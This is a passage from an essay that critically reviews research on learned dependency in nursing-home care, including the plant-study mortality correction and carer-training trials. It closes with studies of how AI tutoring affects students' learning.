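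Someone who stops dressing herself for a good reason may later lose the ability through lack of practice, and then no longer have the choice. Whether that matters depends partly on how sure she can be that help will continue.

### What observation cannot prove about cause

According to the theory of learned dependency, carers' reactions make residents more dependent over time. Lag analysis shows which behaviours tend to follow which within seconds or minutes, and these patterns are compatible with several other explanations.

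One problem is that the coding probably creates some of the association between residents' dependent acts and aides' support for dependence, whatever the residents have learned. Accepting help counted as a dependent act, and a person can only accept help that someone is offering or giving. Once an aide has started putting stockings on a resident, the observer may code the resident as dependent in one interval and the aide as supporting dependence in the next, although both are only continuing a task the aide began.

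The Berlin data also suggest that carers often acted first and residents responded. When a partner told a resident to do something, whether to accept help or to manage alone, she usually did it. Independent self-care also often followed when a partner left. This could be because aides leave residents who can cope, but it may be just as common for residents to cope because the aide has left. If carers' instructions directly produce most of the dependence, it might fall as soon as the instructions changed, without residents having to unlearn anything.

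Differences in what residents need can also confound these observations. On a morning when a resident's hands are stiff, she will do less for herself and the aide will rightly do more. The pattern in the 1983 study was similar whatever the residents' health, so differences in health between residents probably don't explain it, though day-to-day changes in a resident's health still could.

If carers' attention gradually teaches dependence, residents who have lived in a home for years should be more dependent than newcomers, and people should become more dependent over six months. The 1983 study found neither, which is the most awkward result for the theory. Perhaps most of the learning happens in the first weeks, which the study would have missed because even the newest group had been there for at least two months. Or the frailest residents may have died sooner, leaving unusually robust people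 among those with the longest stays. Lukas raises the second possibility and notes that the researchers called for studies that followed residents over time.

These studies also provide less evidence than the number of recorded acts suggests. Some recorded more than 20,000 acts, but from only a few dozen residents in one or two homes, and the ward in the first study had six staff. Acts by the same aide are not independent, because she has her own habits. Finding the same pattern in several homes is more persuasive than any single significance test.

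In a study published in 1994, Baltes's group trained carers to respond differently to residents, to test whether this would change residents' behaviour. Baltes and Wahl report that such attempts led to more independent behaviour.

### Whether the scripts still appear

Later researchers have mostly asked broader questions than Baltes did. In *The influence of nursing home residency on the capacities of low-dependency older adults*, Walsh and Waldmann (2008) compared 50 residents of 17 Irish nursing homes, none of them severely impaired, with 50 people living in the community. They tested memory, attention, sight, hearing and dexterity, and asked about depression and self-esteem. A statistical procedure that grouped similar people put 48 community residents in one group and 44 nursing-home residents in the other.

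This is weaker evidence that homes reduce people's abilities than it looks, because the nursing-home residents were on average almost nine years older (80.1 against 71.4). Walsh and Waldmann also recruited the community residents through community and active-retirement groups, which probably attract unusually capable people. They rightly say that they can't attribute cause.

Six nursing-home residents were exceptions and performed like the people in the community. Two of them still drove, one was an 88-year-old man who had just published his autobiography, and another was an 87-year-old woman who helped deliver meals on wheels. All six lived in homes with at least some flexibility in the daily timetable, whereas eight of the 17 homes allowed none. A flexible home might help people stay active, but active people may also choose homes that let them come and go.

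Custers, Kuin and colleagues (2011) came closer to Baltes's method in *Need support and wellbeing during morning care activities*. They filmed each resident of four Dutch nursing homes three times during morning care, with a different carer each time. They rated how well carers met residents' needs for connection, autonomy and a sense of competence, and the average rating was moderate. Residents felt better during care when carers met these needs more fully, but it was unclear whether this affected their lives in general.

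Carers gave more of this support to residents with greater impairments. This would fit an independence-ignore script, in which people who can manage get less attention. But it could also simply reflect how long the tasks took, since carers who spend longer with someone have more opportunity to be kind and offer choices. Ratings of a whole morning's care can't show what followed a particular act.

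There is even less evidence about people with dementia. As recently as 2020, *Autonomy Support of Nursing Home Residents With Dementia in Staff-Resident Interactions* stated that it was unknown how much staff support residents' autonomy in daily practice, and used observations of care to explore this. In 2026 Dannefer and colleagues still called the dependency-support script a typical form of communication in nursing homes, but their quantitative evidence came from Baltes and Wahl's work decades earlier.

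The scripts may well be as common now as they were in 1980. Staff still face the pressures that would encourage them, and Emily, who could eat her pudding once someone gave her the spoon, was living in a good home. But nobody seems to have repeated the sequential analysis on a comparable scale in recent homes, where residents are often frailer than Baltes's were. A new study would also need to test separately what each resident can do. If a woman with advanced dementia can't dress herself, an aide who dresses her is giving necessary care, but Baltes's observers would have coded it the same way as dressing a woman who could do it herself.

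## Experiments giving residents more choice or too much help

An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity in Baltes's observations by assigning help at random instead of recording the help that aides choose to give. The residents who get more help then won't, on average, have stiffer hands or worse memories than the others to begin with. American psychologists ran several experiments of this kind in the 1970s and early 1980s. Most gave residents more say over some part of their lives, and one gave them help they didn't need.

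### Two floors of a Connecticut nursing home

The best-known study is Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). Langer and Rodin suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing left to decide, and that letting them make decisions might reverse some of the damage.

The researchers picked two floors with similar residents, 47 people on the fourth floor and 44 on the second, and randomly chose which floor would get which treatment. At a meeting on the fourth floor, the home's administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose which night to see a film, and each could have a plant to look after. At a separate meeting on the second floor, the administrator told residents that the staff were responsible for looking after them. These residents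 also got plants and a film, but nurses watered the plants and the staff chose the film night.

The plant was only one part of a package, so the experiment, often called "the plant study", can't show which part mattered. The second floor's residents had just heard that other people would see to their happiness, so they were not an untreated group. If the floors later differed, the first speech might have helped or the second might have done harm.

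Langer and Rodin questioned residents a week before the meetings and three weeks after. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, only 45 residents answered, about half of those on the two floors. The fourth floor's average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while the second floor's fell from 5.99 to 5.84. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant but only about half a point, and the fourth floor had been happier to begin with.

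The overall ratings, which drew on nurses and interviewers as well as the residents, changed far more. Langer and Rodin reported that 93% of the responsibility group had improved and 71% of the comparison group had become more debilitated. It is hard to believe that seven in ten people in stable care deteriorated within three weeks. The nurses didn't know what the experiment was about, but each floor had its own nurses, so differences between the nurses could have been mistaken for differences between the residents. Attendance at a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar was a measure less dependent on raters' judgement. Ten residents from the fourth floor entered, and one from the second.

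### The deaths and the correction

When Rodin and Langer went back eighteen months after the meetings, nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents as more active and sociable, though they could only rate people who were alive and still living there. The study became famous for its finding about the number of deaths.

| Floor | Died | Lived | Total | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (responsibility) | 7 | 40 | 47 | 15% |
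| Second (comparison) | 13 | 31 | 44 | 30% |

About 25% of the home's residents had died in the 18 months before the experiment, so the fourth floor's death rate was lower than usual and the second floor's was slightly higher.

Rodin and Langer's 1977 paper reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference. A z-score is a difference divided by its standard error, which is how much such differences typically vary by chance. If the treatments had no effect, chance would produce a z-score at least that large in about one in 600 experiments. A year later, Rodin and Langer published a short correction. Hall, in *Hotels and houseplants*, quotes the correction as changing the z-score to 1.73 and calling the outcome "only marginally significant". Chance would produce a z-score at least that large in about one in 12 experiments.

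In 2014, the psychologist Christopher Green looked up the correction for a mailing list of psychology teachers. His message, which his colleague Stuart McKelvie passed on, gives the corrected figure as 1.74, with a p-value of 0.0818. Green also ran the more usual chi-square test on the numbers of deaths and got 2.84, short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. He doubted that a leading journal would have published the finding if the original paper had given the right figure.

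Hall goes further and concludes that the treatment had no true effect on mortality, which doesn't follow. The death rate was 14.7 percentage points lower on the responsibility floor than on the comparison floor. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points higher to about 32 points lower, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one.

Even the corrected z-score is too generous, because it treats the 91 residents as if each had been assigned separately. Hall points out that one floor might have had better staff, more sunlight or fitter residents. A bout of influenza on one floor could also have caused several deaths at once. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping reduces the effective size of a sample:

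design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ measures how much more alike people in the same group are than people in different groups. With about 45 residents per floor and a modest ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.2. The 91 residents then provide about as much information as 28 people assigned individually, and the z-score drops to about 1. This ρ is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate it from data with one floor per treatment. For the same reason, no calculation can separate the effect of the speech from that of the floor.

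The correction reached few readers. The clinical psychologist James Coyne counted 848 citations of the plant study and six of the correction, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* in the trade magazine McKnight's. In 2010, more than 30 years after the correction, Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* still reported that choices and plants had helped the residents live longer.

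Coyne thinks any effect on mortality was probably spurious. Much of his anger is about Langer's later work, such as a plan to shrink tumours by surrounding cancer patients with reminders of an earlier time, which has no bearing on what happened in the nursing home. He also concedes that much psychology from the 1970s, including his own, would not meet current standards. McKelvie, who had taught the nursing-home experiments for years, reread them, found no serious errors apart from the one about deaths, and still thought the rest of the work respectable.

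McKelvie is right that the deaths were a small part of the results, but the problem with the floors affects every result. The study gives reason to suspect that responsibility makes residents more active, but it is too weak to cite as evidence that control lengthens life.

### Later versions of the experiment

Banziger and Roush ran a similar experiment with bird feeders. The World Database of Happiness's *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes 40 residents of an Ohio nursing home in three groups. The first group heard a talk about making their own decisions, and each resident had a feeder outside the window, with instructions to tell the staff when the food ran low. The second group heard "your happiness is our responsibility", and the third was a control.

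Banziger and Roush reported benefits for the residents with feeders. Unlike Langer and Rodin, they gave the object to only one group. A resident confined to her room may enjoy seeing birds at the window every day whether or not she is responsible for the feeder. A fourth group, with feeders that the staff looked after, would have separated the effect of responsibility from the pleasure of watching birds.

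*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared 14 residents who heard a message about personal control, and had real opportunities to use it, with 14 who heard about the home's commitment to serving them. The residents' reports confirmed that the two groups experienced their situations differently. But an experiment with 14 people in each group needs an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that would be remarkably large for a message and a few choices.

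Coyne has suggested a simpler explanation, that plants or pets might do residents good because looking after them changes health-related behaviour. Somebody with a plant has to get up, fetch water and bend down. This would still be a reason to give residents things to do, but the benefit would come from the movement, and a resident with no choice about the plant would get it too.

### Student visits, and what happened after they stopped

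Richard Schulz's 1976 experiment came closer to the triadic design. Schulz randomly assigned 40 retirement home residents, individually, to four groups of ten. The experiment used a pleasant event, visits from university students. Residents in the first group decided when their student came and how long the student stayed. Those in the second knew when to expect a visit but had no say in it, and those in the third got visits without warning. Schulz matched the amount of visiting across these three groups. The fourth group had no visits.

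Only the first group had any control over the visits, but the second could at least look forward to Thursday afternoon.

| Group | Could choose | Knew in advance | While the visits lasted | After they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Yes | Better health, mood and activity | Declined |
| Prediction only | No | Yes | Better health, mood and activity | Declined |
| Surprise visits | No | No | Much like residents without visits | Stable |
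| No visits | – | – | Baseline | Stable |

After about two months, residents who controlled the visits were doing better than those who had surprise visits or none, but residents who only knew when to expect a visitor were doing about as well as those in control. Schulz concluded that predictability could explain the benefit. Similarly, in the rat experiments, a signal that a shock had ended protected rats that had no control over it. However, Schulz's groups were too small to show that control adds nothing beyond predictability. With ten people in each, two groups had to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant.

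The stranger result is that residents who received surprise visits had just as much company but showed no measurable benefit. Perhaps much of a visit's benefit comes beforehand, when a person has a reason to tidy her room and think of things to say. If so, unannounced care may benefit people less than the same care on a day they know about.

In 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported follow-ups 24, 30 and 42 months after the programme ended. Staff rated each resident's health and "zest for life". The two groups that had benefited declined sharply, while the other two stayed much the same.

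Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the two results differed because residents may have explained their improvement differently, drawing on the theory that Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale published the same year. A resident who feels better because a student visits her can see that the cause lies outside herself and won't last. Langer and Rodin's administrator had told residents on the fourth floor that they had responsibility, and nobody later took it back. Those residents could credit themselves for an improvement, which might be why it seemed to last. This explanation fits both results, but Schulz and Hanusa proposed it after seeing them, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

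The experiment doesn't quite show that giving people control and then removing it leaves them worse off than never giving it. Residents who had only known when to expect visits also declined, and they had no control to lose. Both groups lost something good that they had come to count on, and many of them probably lost a friend. A programme that let residents keep their visits but took away the choice of time would isolate the loss of control, but Schulz didn't run one.

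The decline still matters for two theories in the earlier sections. Critics of the 2016 revision argued that people become helpless by losing an expectation of control. Old people who deteriorate after a programme ends resemble this, although the group with prediction alone weakens the comparison. According to the immunization theory, earlier control should have protected the residents from a later disappointment, but they showed no sign of protection. Their control had been over something pleasant, and Baratta and colleagues suspect that such control doesn't immunize.

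Ten people per group is thin evidence, but it is enough to make it irresponsible for a temporary nursing home programme to start regular visits without a plan for what replaces them. This holds whether or not the theory is right.

### Unneeded help with a jigsaw puzzle

*Induced disability in nursing home patients*, a 1982 paper by Langer and the physician Jerry Avorn, tested the central claim of Baltes's theory, that help itself can make people less able. None of the experiments above tested this. Avorn and Langer randomly divided 72 residents, whose average age was 78, into three groups and gave them a simple jigsaw puzzle.

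Everyone first attempted the puzzle alone, which gave Avorn and Langer a measure of what each person could do. In one group's practice sessions, an experimenter helped them put the pieces together. In a second group's sessions, the experimenter encouraged them but let them put the pieces together themselves. The third group had no sessions. Finally, everyone did a puzzle without help.

Residents who received only encouragement improved. Those who received help did worse than on their first attempt, and those left alone fell in between. The groups differed in both how much of the puzzle they completed and how fast they worked.

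This experiment addresses two of the main problems with the nursing-home observations, because residents were randomly assigned to get help and their first attempt had shown who needed it. Attention probably doesn't explain the drop among the helped residents, since the encouraged residents also spent their sessions with a friendly experimenter.

The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the size of the harm. If the groups were equal, each had 24 people, and two groups of that size must differ by nearly 0.6 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. Because only large estimates pass that threshold, significant results from small trials tend to exaggerate the true effect.

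Lack of practice is the most obvious explanation for part of the result. The encouraged residents handled the pieces themselves in every session, while the others watched somebody else do much of the work, which could account for the gap between the two groups. It less easily explains why residents got worse than they were at the start, because a person who hasn't practised should stay at roughly the same level, as the results for the residents left alone suggest.

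The drop could have come from discouragement. If someone keeps placing pieces for her, a resident may conclude that she looks incapable and begin to agree. Or she may have learned that the experimenter would place a piece whenever she hesitated, and so hesitated again in the final test, when nobody helped. The first explanation is close to helplessness and the second to learned dependency. An experimenter could tell them apart by offering a button that summons help during the test, which a dependent resident should use more than a discouraged one.

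A puzzle also matters much less than dressing or eating. Residents had no strong reason to finish it and no lifelong habit of doing it, and the trial lasted days at most. Someone who has dressed herself for 75 years might be harder to discourage. But an aide who takes over every morning for two years gives far more help than any experimenter did.

Even so, this experiment is the most reliable evidence here that unneeded help can reduce what people later do on their own. The effect appeared with one task over a short time, and the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary care causes it. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with a large sample.

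### Autonomy and wellbeing in aged care

More recently, researchers have mostly asked residents how much autonomy they feel they have. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) covers 30 reports published between 1994 and 2022, with 2,668 people in total. It uses self-determination theory, which holds that people do well when they feel that they act willingly, are capable and are close to others.

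Bradshaw and colleagues use terms differently from helplessness research. In their paper, "control" means the experience of being controlled by others, so a resident with a lot of it is badly off. "Autonomy" means acting willingly, whether alone or with help. They call the willing use of help "autonomous reliance", which is close to the kind of dependence that Baltes defended in her later work.

Across 18 studies, autonomy and wellbeing had a correlation of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.39). If both follow a normal distribution, about 61% of residents with above-average autonomy would have above-average wellbeing, compared with 39% of the rest. The correlation was similar for psychological (0.33) and physical wellbeing (0.28). Feeling controlled correlated negatively with wellbeing, but more weakly (−0.16) and less consistently.

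These are solid findings about which experiences go together, but they can't show that autonomy improves wellbeing. A depressed resident may see fewer choices than other residents of the same building do, and Bradshaw and colleagues cite evidence that in some places depression is four times as common among people in aged care as among older people living in the community. Staff also have good reason to leave more decisions to residents who are well. Longitudinal studies would help establish whether autonomy or wellbeing comes first, but Bradshaw and colleagues note a lack of them.

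The measures are also broad. Bradshaw and colleagues counted feeling capable and feeling close to others, as well as having a choice, as experiences of autonomy. Some of the 0.33 may therefore reflect that people with good relationships are happier, and we can learn little from that about whether a resident should choose her own film night.

The review found only two randomized trials, too few and too different to combine. Programmes meant to give residents more experience of autonomy reduced anxiety in one and increased physical activity in the other. Because treatments were randomly assigned, these trials support a causal claim that the 18 correlational studies can't, but neither replicates the other because their outcomes differed. Both trials tested giving residents more autonomy. The evidence on whether residents lose abilities when somebody else does everything for them still comes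 largely from a jigsaw puzzle experiment with 72 people.

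## Trials that train carers to support independence

If carers' responses keep residents dependent, residents should do more for themselves once carers respond differently. Elaine Brody's group at the Philadelphia Geriatric Center tested a broader version of this idea before Baltes had published her observations, in *Excess Disabilities of Mentally Impaired Aged* (Brody, Kleban and colleagues, 1971). They spent a year treating old women who lived at the centre, and planned each woman's treatment around her excess disabilities, the things she did worse than her impairments could explain. The treated women improved more on these than women who received the centre's usual care. But when the group examined the women again, less than a year after the treatment had stopped, the gains had gone.

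Learned dependency theory predicts this relapse if the staff went back to their old responses. Dementia could also explain it, since it usually gets worse whatever the staff do. The treatment differed from woman to woman and covered much more than how aides responded to washing and dressing, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from those responses.

Gains don't always disappear so completely. *Are the effects of a non-drug multimodal activation therapy of dementia sustainable?* (Luttenberger, Hofner and Graessel, 2012) followed up a randomised trial with 61 dementia patients in five Bavarian nursing homes. The treated patients exercised, practised daily activities and did mental tasks for two hours a day, six days a week, for a year. Ten months after the programme ended, both groups had declined, but the treated patients were still better at daily activities. But they had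 received about 600 hours of practice, far more than most programmes offer.

### The 1994 staff training study

Baltes, Neumann and Zank (1994), in *Maintenance and Rehabilitation of Independence in Old Age*, tried to change the two scripts that Baltes's group had observed by training the carers. The residents received no treatment. The training covered ageing, communication and behaviour modification (changing what someone does by changing what follows it). Carers learned to notice and encourage what a resident did for herself, and to stop taking over automatically.

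Observers recorded how carers and residents behaved before and after the training, and did the same in a comparison group whose carers had no training. The comparison group helped rule out other explanations for any change, such as a new ward manager or the end of a flu outbreak. Afterwards, the trained carers supported independence more often, and their residents did more for themselves.

This is much better evidence that carers' behaviour affects residents' behaviour than the earlier observations were, because the researchers changed the carers' behaviour first. But the residents may just have gone along with new instructions, as residents in the Berlin homes tended to do, so it doesn't show that they had unlearned anything. If they were only following instructions, their dependence could come back as soon as a different aide was on duty.

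The carers also knew they had been trained and were being watched. They may have behaved differently when no observer was in the room.

Heidelberg University describes a similar project in homes for older people with intellectual disabilities, which Kruse, Grüner and Ding-Greiner reported in 2002. The training was meant to give staff a more detailed picture of what each resident could do. The researchers videotaped daily care before and after the training, again with a control group, and reported "highly significant" increases in residents' independence and everyday competence. This means the increases were unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how large they were.

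### What the carer does during a task

Two approaches have since turned the general advice to support independence into practical routines. Barbara Resnick, a nursing researcher at the University of Maryland, and her colleagues developed function-focused care, mainly for nursing homes and assisted living. They assess what each resident can still do and agree on goals with her. They also train the staff, and a nurse then coaches the staff on the ward.

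Suppose a woman with moderate dementia needs a wash. In ordinary care, the aide may do all the washing in five minutes. In function-focused care, the aide puts the basin within reach, hands her a warm, wet cloth and asks her to wash her face. If she doesn't start, the aide mimes the movement. If that doesn't work, the aide puts a hand over hers, starts the movement with her, then lets go. The aide washes only the parts she can't manage. Most of the skill is in waiting long enough before giving more help.

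Carers can divide a task into very small steps. *What is the problem of dependency?* (van der Weele, Bredewold and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of staff doing this in Dutch group homes for people with intellectual disabilities. The carer loaded a fork and handed it to a resident who could lift it but not load it, and put a single bite on a separate plate for a resident who could pick up food but not cut it. The risk of choking limited this approach, because residents who swallowed badly or ate too fast needed supervision.

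Sometimes the carer only needs to change the surroundings. Lukas gives the example of a resident with poor sight who may be able to eat alone if her food is always in the same places on the tray. If someone feeds her instead, she may lose the ability to guide a fork to her mouth. The gerontologist M. Powell Lawton proposed that the less competent people are, the more their behaviour depends on their surroundings (the environmental docility hypothesis). If he was right, small changes in care should matter most for the frailest people.

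Reablement applies similar principles to people living at home, but it usually lasts only some weeks, whereas function-focused care has no planned end. The older person chooses goals, such as showering alone or getting to the shop, and therapists and home carers help her practise. They may also fit a rail or find an easier way of doing the task. The aim is for her to need less home care afterwards.

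### Three different outcomes

Researchers who write that "independence improved" may mean that carers behaved differently, that people did more for themselves, or that people became able to do more. These don't always happen together. An aide may begin offering a washcloth to a woman who never takes it. Another woman may start washing her own face the first time an aide offers her the washcloth, although she could have done it all along. A third may wash herself no more than before but prove stronger and steadier when a therapist tests her.

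The theory of learned dependency concerns what people do for themselves, so successful treatment should lead them to do more of what they already can. Any change in their ability should come later, through practice.

People with severe dementia can sometimes do much more than they usually do. Edelson's *The Mentally Impaired Aged* describes a Toronto project that ran from 1969 to 1973 on a floor of 43 residents. Nursing staff and activity staff described the same residents very differently. Residents who were cooperative and involved in group activities could be stubborn with the aides in the morning, and they did not function as well in daily care. Edelson's colleagues chose a demonstration project over a controlled study so that they could change course as they learned. The project therefore gives good reason to suspect excess disability, but it can't show how much of that disability better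 care would remove.

Programmes that train residents directly aim more at ability. One of them, SimA-P, combined mental and physical exercises for nursing-home residents. *Effects of a multimodal activation program (SimA-P) in residents of nursing homes* reports how their independence in daily activities changed:

| Group | Worse | No change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (83 residents) | 30.1% | 44.6% | 25.3% |
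| Control (131 residents) | 45.8% | 47.3% | 6.9% |

More of the trained residents declined than improved, but they did far better than the control group, in which nearly seven residents declined for every one who improved. A study that measured only improvement would have missed much of the benefit. A rating of daily independence doesn't show whether a resident grew stronger or started using strength she already had.

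The Cochrane review *Physical rehabilitation for older people in long-term care* (Crocker, Forster and colleagues, 2013) covered 67 trials with about 6,300 participants. In the seven trials that used the Barthel Index, a measure of daily activities, rehabilitation improved scores by about 6 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 2 to 11). Exercise therefore probably helps residents a little, but these results don't show how carers' responses affect residents' independence.

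### Randomised trials of function-focused care and reablement

Resnick, Gruber-Baldini and colleagues (2009) ran an early trial of function-focused care, then called restorative care, with 487 residents of 12 nursing homes (*Nursing Home Resident Outcomes from the Res-Care Intervention*). Residents in the homes that adopted it did better on tests of walking and balance and on some daily activities, including bathing. But with only 12 homes, one or two unusually good or bad ones could substantially affect the comparison.

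*Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls for residents in long term care?* (Kerse, Peri and colleagues, 2008) reports more discouraging results from a larger trial, of 682 people in 41 homes in New Zealand. A nurse set a goal with each resident in the programme and built activities towards it into the resident's day, and the home's care assistants were supposed to keep these going. Residents in the other homes received social visits, so extra company could not account for a difference. The programme had no effect overall. Residents with normal cognition may have kept more of their function, but those with cognitive impairment were more likely to become depressed if they were in the programme.

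The largest of these trials tested occupational therapy for stroke survivors, together with training for their carers. In *An occupational therapy intervention for residents with stroke related disabilities in UK care homes*, Sackley, Walker and colleagues (2015) randomised 228 British care homes with 1,042 residents who had had a stroke. After three months, the difference between the groups on a 20-point version of the Barthel Index was 0.19 points (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.70). Most of the residents were severely disabled at the start. The trial is strong evidence against a large average benefit for people like them, but weaker evidence about residents who could do a lot for themselves but don't.

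Cochrane, Furlong and colleagues (2016) included only two trials in their review, *Time-limited home-care reablement services for maintaining and improving the functional independence of older adults*. After nine to twelve months, people who had reablement functioned 0.30 standard deviations better than people who had ordinary home care (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.53, 249 people). If the estimate is right, about 62% of people who had reablement would function better than the average person who had ordinary home care. But the reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality, so the real effect could easily be quite different.

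In one of those two trials, the result depended on which outcome was measured. Tuntland, Aaslund and colleagues (2015), in *Reablement in community-dwelling older adults*, randomised 61 people in Norway. Those who had reablement rated their performance of activities they cared about roughly 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale than the control group did, but the groups did not differ reliably on physical tests. People may have made better use of the abilities they had, as the theory of learned dependency would suggest. They may also have rated themselves generously because they knew they had received the new service.

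Rooijackers and colleagues (2021) tested training for carers in *Effectiveness of a reablement training program for homecare staff on older adults' sedentary behavior*, a trial with 264 Dutch home-care clients. After a year, clients of the trained teams spent no less time sitting or lying than other clients. Activity monitors measured this, so the result did not depend on reports from carers or clients. Sitting time is a demanding test of the training, though, because a client can wash and dress herself every morning and still sit for as long as before.

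### Why the effects are small

Much of the dependence in nursing homes comes from illness. Caljouw, Cools and Gussekloo (2014), in *Natural course of care dependency in residents of long-term care facilities*, followed 890 residents of 21 Dutch facilities, about three quarters of whom had dementia. Nurses rated each resident on 15 needs, such as eating, dressing and mobility, and the researchers divided residents into three levels of dependency. Six months later, 10% of survivors were at a less dependent level, 65% were at the same level and 25% were at a more dependent one.

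These percentages slightly understate how much residents changed, because those at the top level could not improve and those at the bottom could not decline. Of the residents who could improve, 15% did, and of those who could decline, 37% did. At least 29% of the original group died within a year.

In a study by Caljouw and colleagues, the most dependent residents had been on their ward for a median of 31 months, compared with 12 months for the least dependent. Years of unneeded help could explain this difference, but after adjustment for other factors, length of stay did not predict how residents changed over the next six months, whereas dementia, incontinence, cancer and age did. This fits poorly with the idea that homes keep making residents more dependent year after year. Ordinary care may still have caused some of the decline that looks natural, since everyone in the study received it.

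If only some residents have excess disability, the average across all residents will hide most of what happens to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in every 100 residents could do more if carers responded differently, that training changes the care of half of these, and that each of those 15 gains 10 points on a 100-point scale. The average gain across the 100 is only 1.5 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and more if it randomised whole homes. Sackley and colleagues' result is compatible with an average gain of that size. Researchers could learn more by first finding residents who do less than they can, as Brody did, and enrolling only them.

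Training may also fail to change the care. A null result for residents counts against the theory only if carers responded differently, and many trials measure this poorly. *A realist review of the contribution of person-centred cultures to the management of depression in nursing homes* (Omisore, Teeling and Frawley, 2026) drew on 30 papers to work out when better care becomes established. It points to staff education, supportive leaders and organisations that make the new way of working possible. The review was about depression and excluded no paper for weak methods, so this is a plausible explanation of poor delivery more than a tested one.

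Pinder tested whether success and failure affect the staff's own work, as the theory of learned helplessness suggests. Trained nursing-home staff set goals for reducing residents' incontinence, and Pinder compared those who met their goals, those who didn't, and untrained staff. The main analyses found no significant difference among the three groups. On other measures, residents of trained staff appeared to drink more and be more independent, but these secondary findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them, because the main result was null. The comparison was also weak because staff were not randomly assigned to the success and failure groups but sorted by their own results.

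Time is a more obvious obstacle. An aide who gives eight residents ten extra minutes each to wash and dress needs another 80 minutes before breakfast, and in Lukas's experiments time pressure weakened even the intention to support independence. A resident who relearns to dress alone may eventually need less help, but one who forks up her own food probably won't, because a carer still has to cut it, place it and watch her eat. Van der Weele and colleagues argue that efforts to reduce dependency can in this sense tie a person more closely to her carer. The extra work does not necessarily make the job feel worse. In the SimA-P study, ratings of occupational stress worsened in 48% of cases in the training group and 77% in the control group.

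Some people would also rather have the help, perhaps because they are in pain or want to save their energy for the afternoon, as Baltes came to accept. The higher risk of depression among the cognitively impaired residents in Kerse and colleagues' trial is a reason not to push independence regardless of what residents want. The programme may have raised that risk by repeatedly confronting them with things they could no longer do.

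What looks like unwillingness can be caused by shame. On the Toronto floor, a deeply religious woman called Mrs Shore screamed and sang bawdy songs whenever staff bathed her. She was heavy, and two male orderlies had to lift her into the bath. Edelson asked whether she was ashamed, and she said yes. Edelson sent the orderlies out and promised that the staff would always cover her when the men had to lift her. Mrs Shore stopped screaming, and the aide helped her wash. Rewarding her for cooperating would not have addressed her shame.

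### How reversible learned dependency is

The trials support fairly optimistic conclusions about what people do, but much more cautious ones about what they are able to do. In the 1994 study, residents did more for themselves after carers changed their behaviour, which would be hard to explain if the residents' dependence had come only from impairment or from a fixed belief that they were helpless. Emily's pudding is a small example of this. People who still have the ability to do something may stop depending on help almost as soon as someone offers them the chance to act and waits.

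Lost ability takes longer to recover, and some may never come back. A woman who has not stood up unaided for two years has probably lost muscle as well as the habit of standing. Changing how an aide responds to her won't restore that strength unless it leads her to practise standing a great deal. In most of these trials, residents' abilities were already declining, so slowing the decline may be the best achievable result.

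Residents also seem to stay more independent only if carers keep responding in the new way. Brody's group lost its gains, which suggests this, but the women's dementia could also explain the loss. A direct test would be to train staff in many homes, wait until residents were doing more, and then stop the coaching in a randomly chosen half of the homes. If residents in those homes became dependent again while their tested abilities stayed the same, the carers' responses would be the likely cause.

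None of these trials enrolled healthy adults who had become dependent only because someone had done everything for them. Such people would retain far more ability than nursing-home residents with dementia, so their dependence might be easier to reverse. But they might have less reason to reverse it if the help was good and they expected it to last.

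## What happens to effort and skill when people use AI

Most people who use AI assistants are healthy, and many hand over work they could do themselves or are supposed to be learning to do. Researchers can also take the AI away for a few minutes without harming anyone, which they couldn't do with care in a nursing home. The most useful experiments let some people work with an AI, remove it, and then compare them with people who worked alone throughout.

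### School mathematics with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with "GPT Base", which gave them unrestricted use of OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used "GPT Tutor", a version with safeguards for learning, and a control group practised without AI.

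The students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a Stanford summary of the study, attributes the worse exam results to students using GPT-4 as a "crutch", and says the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm. The harm therefore depended on how the AI helped. Similarly, Avorn and Langer's residents improved when an experimenter encouraged them and got worse when he placed the pieces for them.

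The GPT Base students did less of the practice themselves than the control group did. Their lower exam scores suggest that they learned less than they would have alone, not that they lost a skill. They were still learning the material, and may well have known more mathematics at the end than at the start.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. A student can't tell from a page of correct answers whether she could produce them again.

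*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks for the same effect outside an experiment, in millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The analysis relies on differences in how easily problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students are supervised. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. Other changes in unsupervised work over those years could also explain this result, and FutureEd's *From the Field* notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed.

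### Giving up after the help has gone

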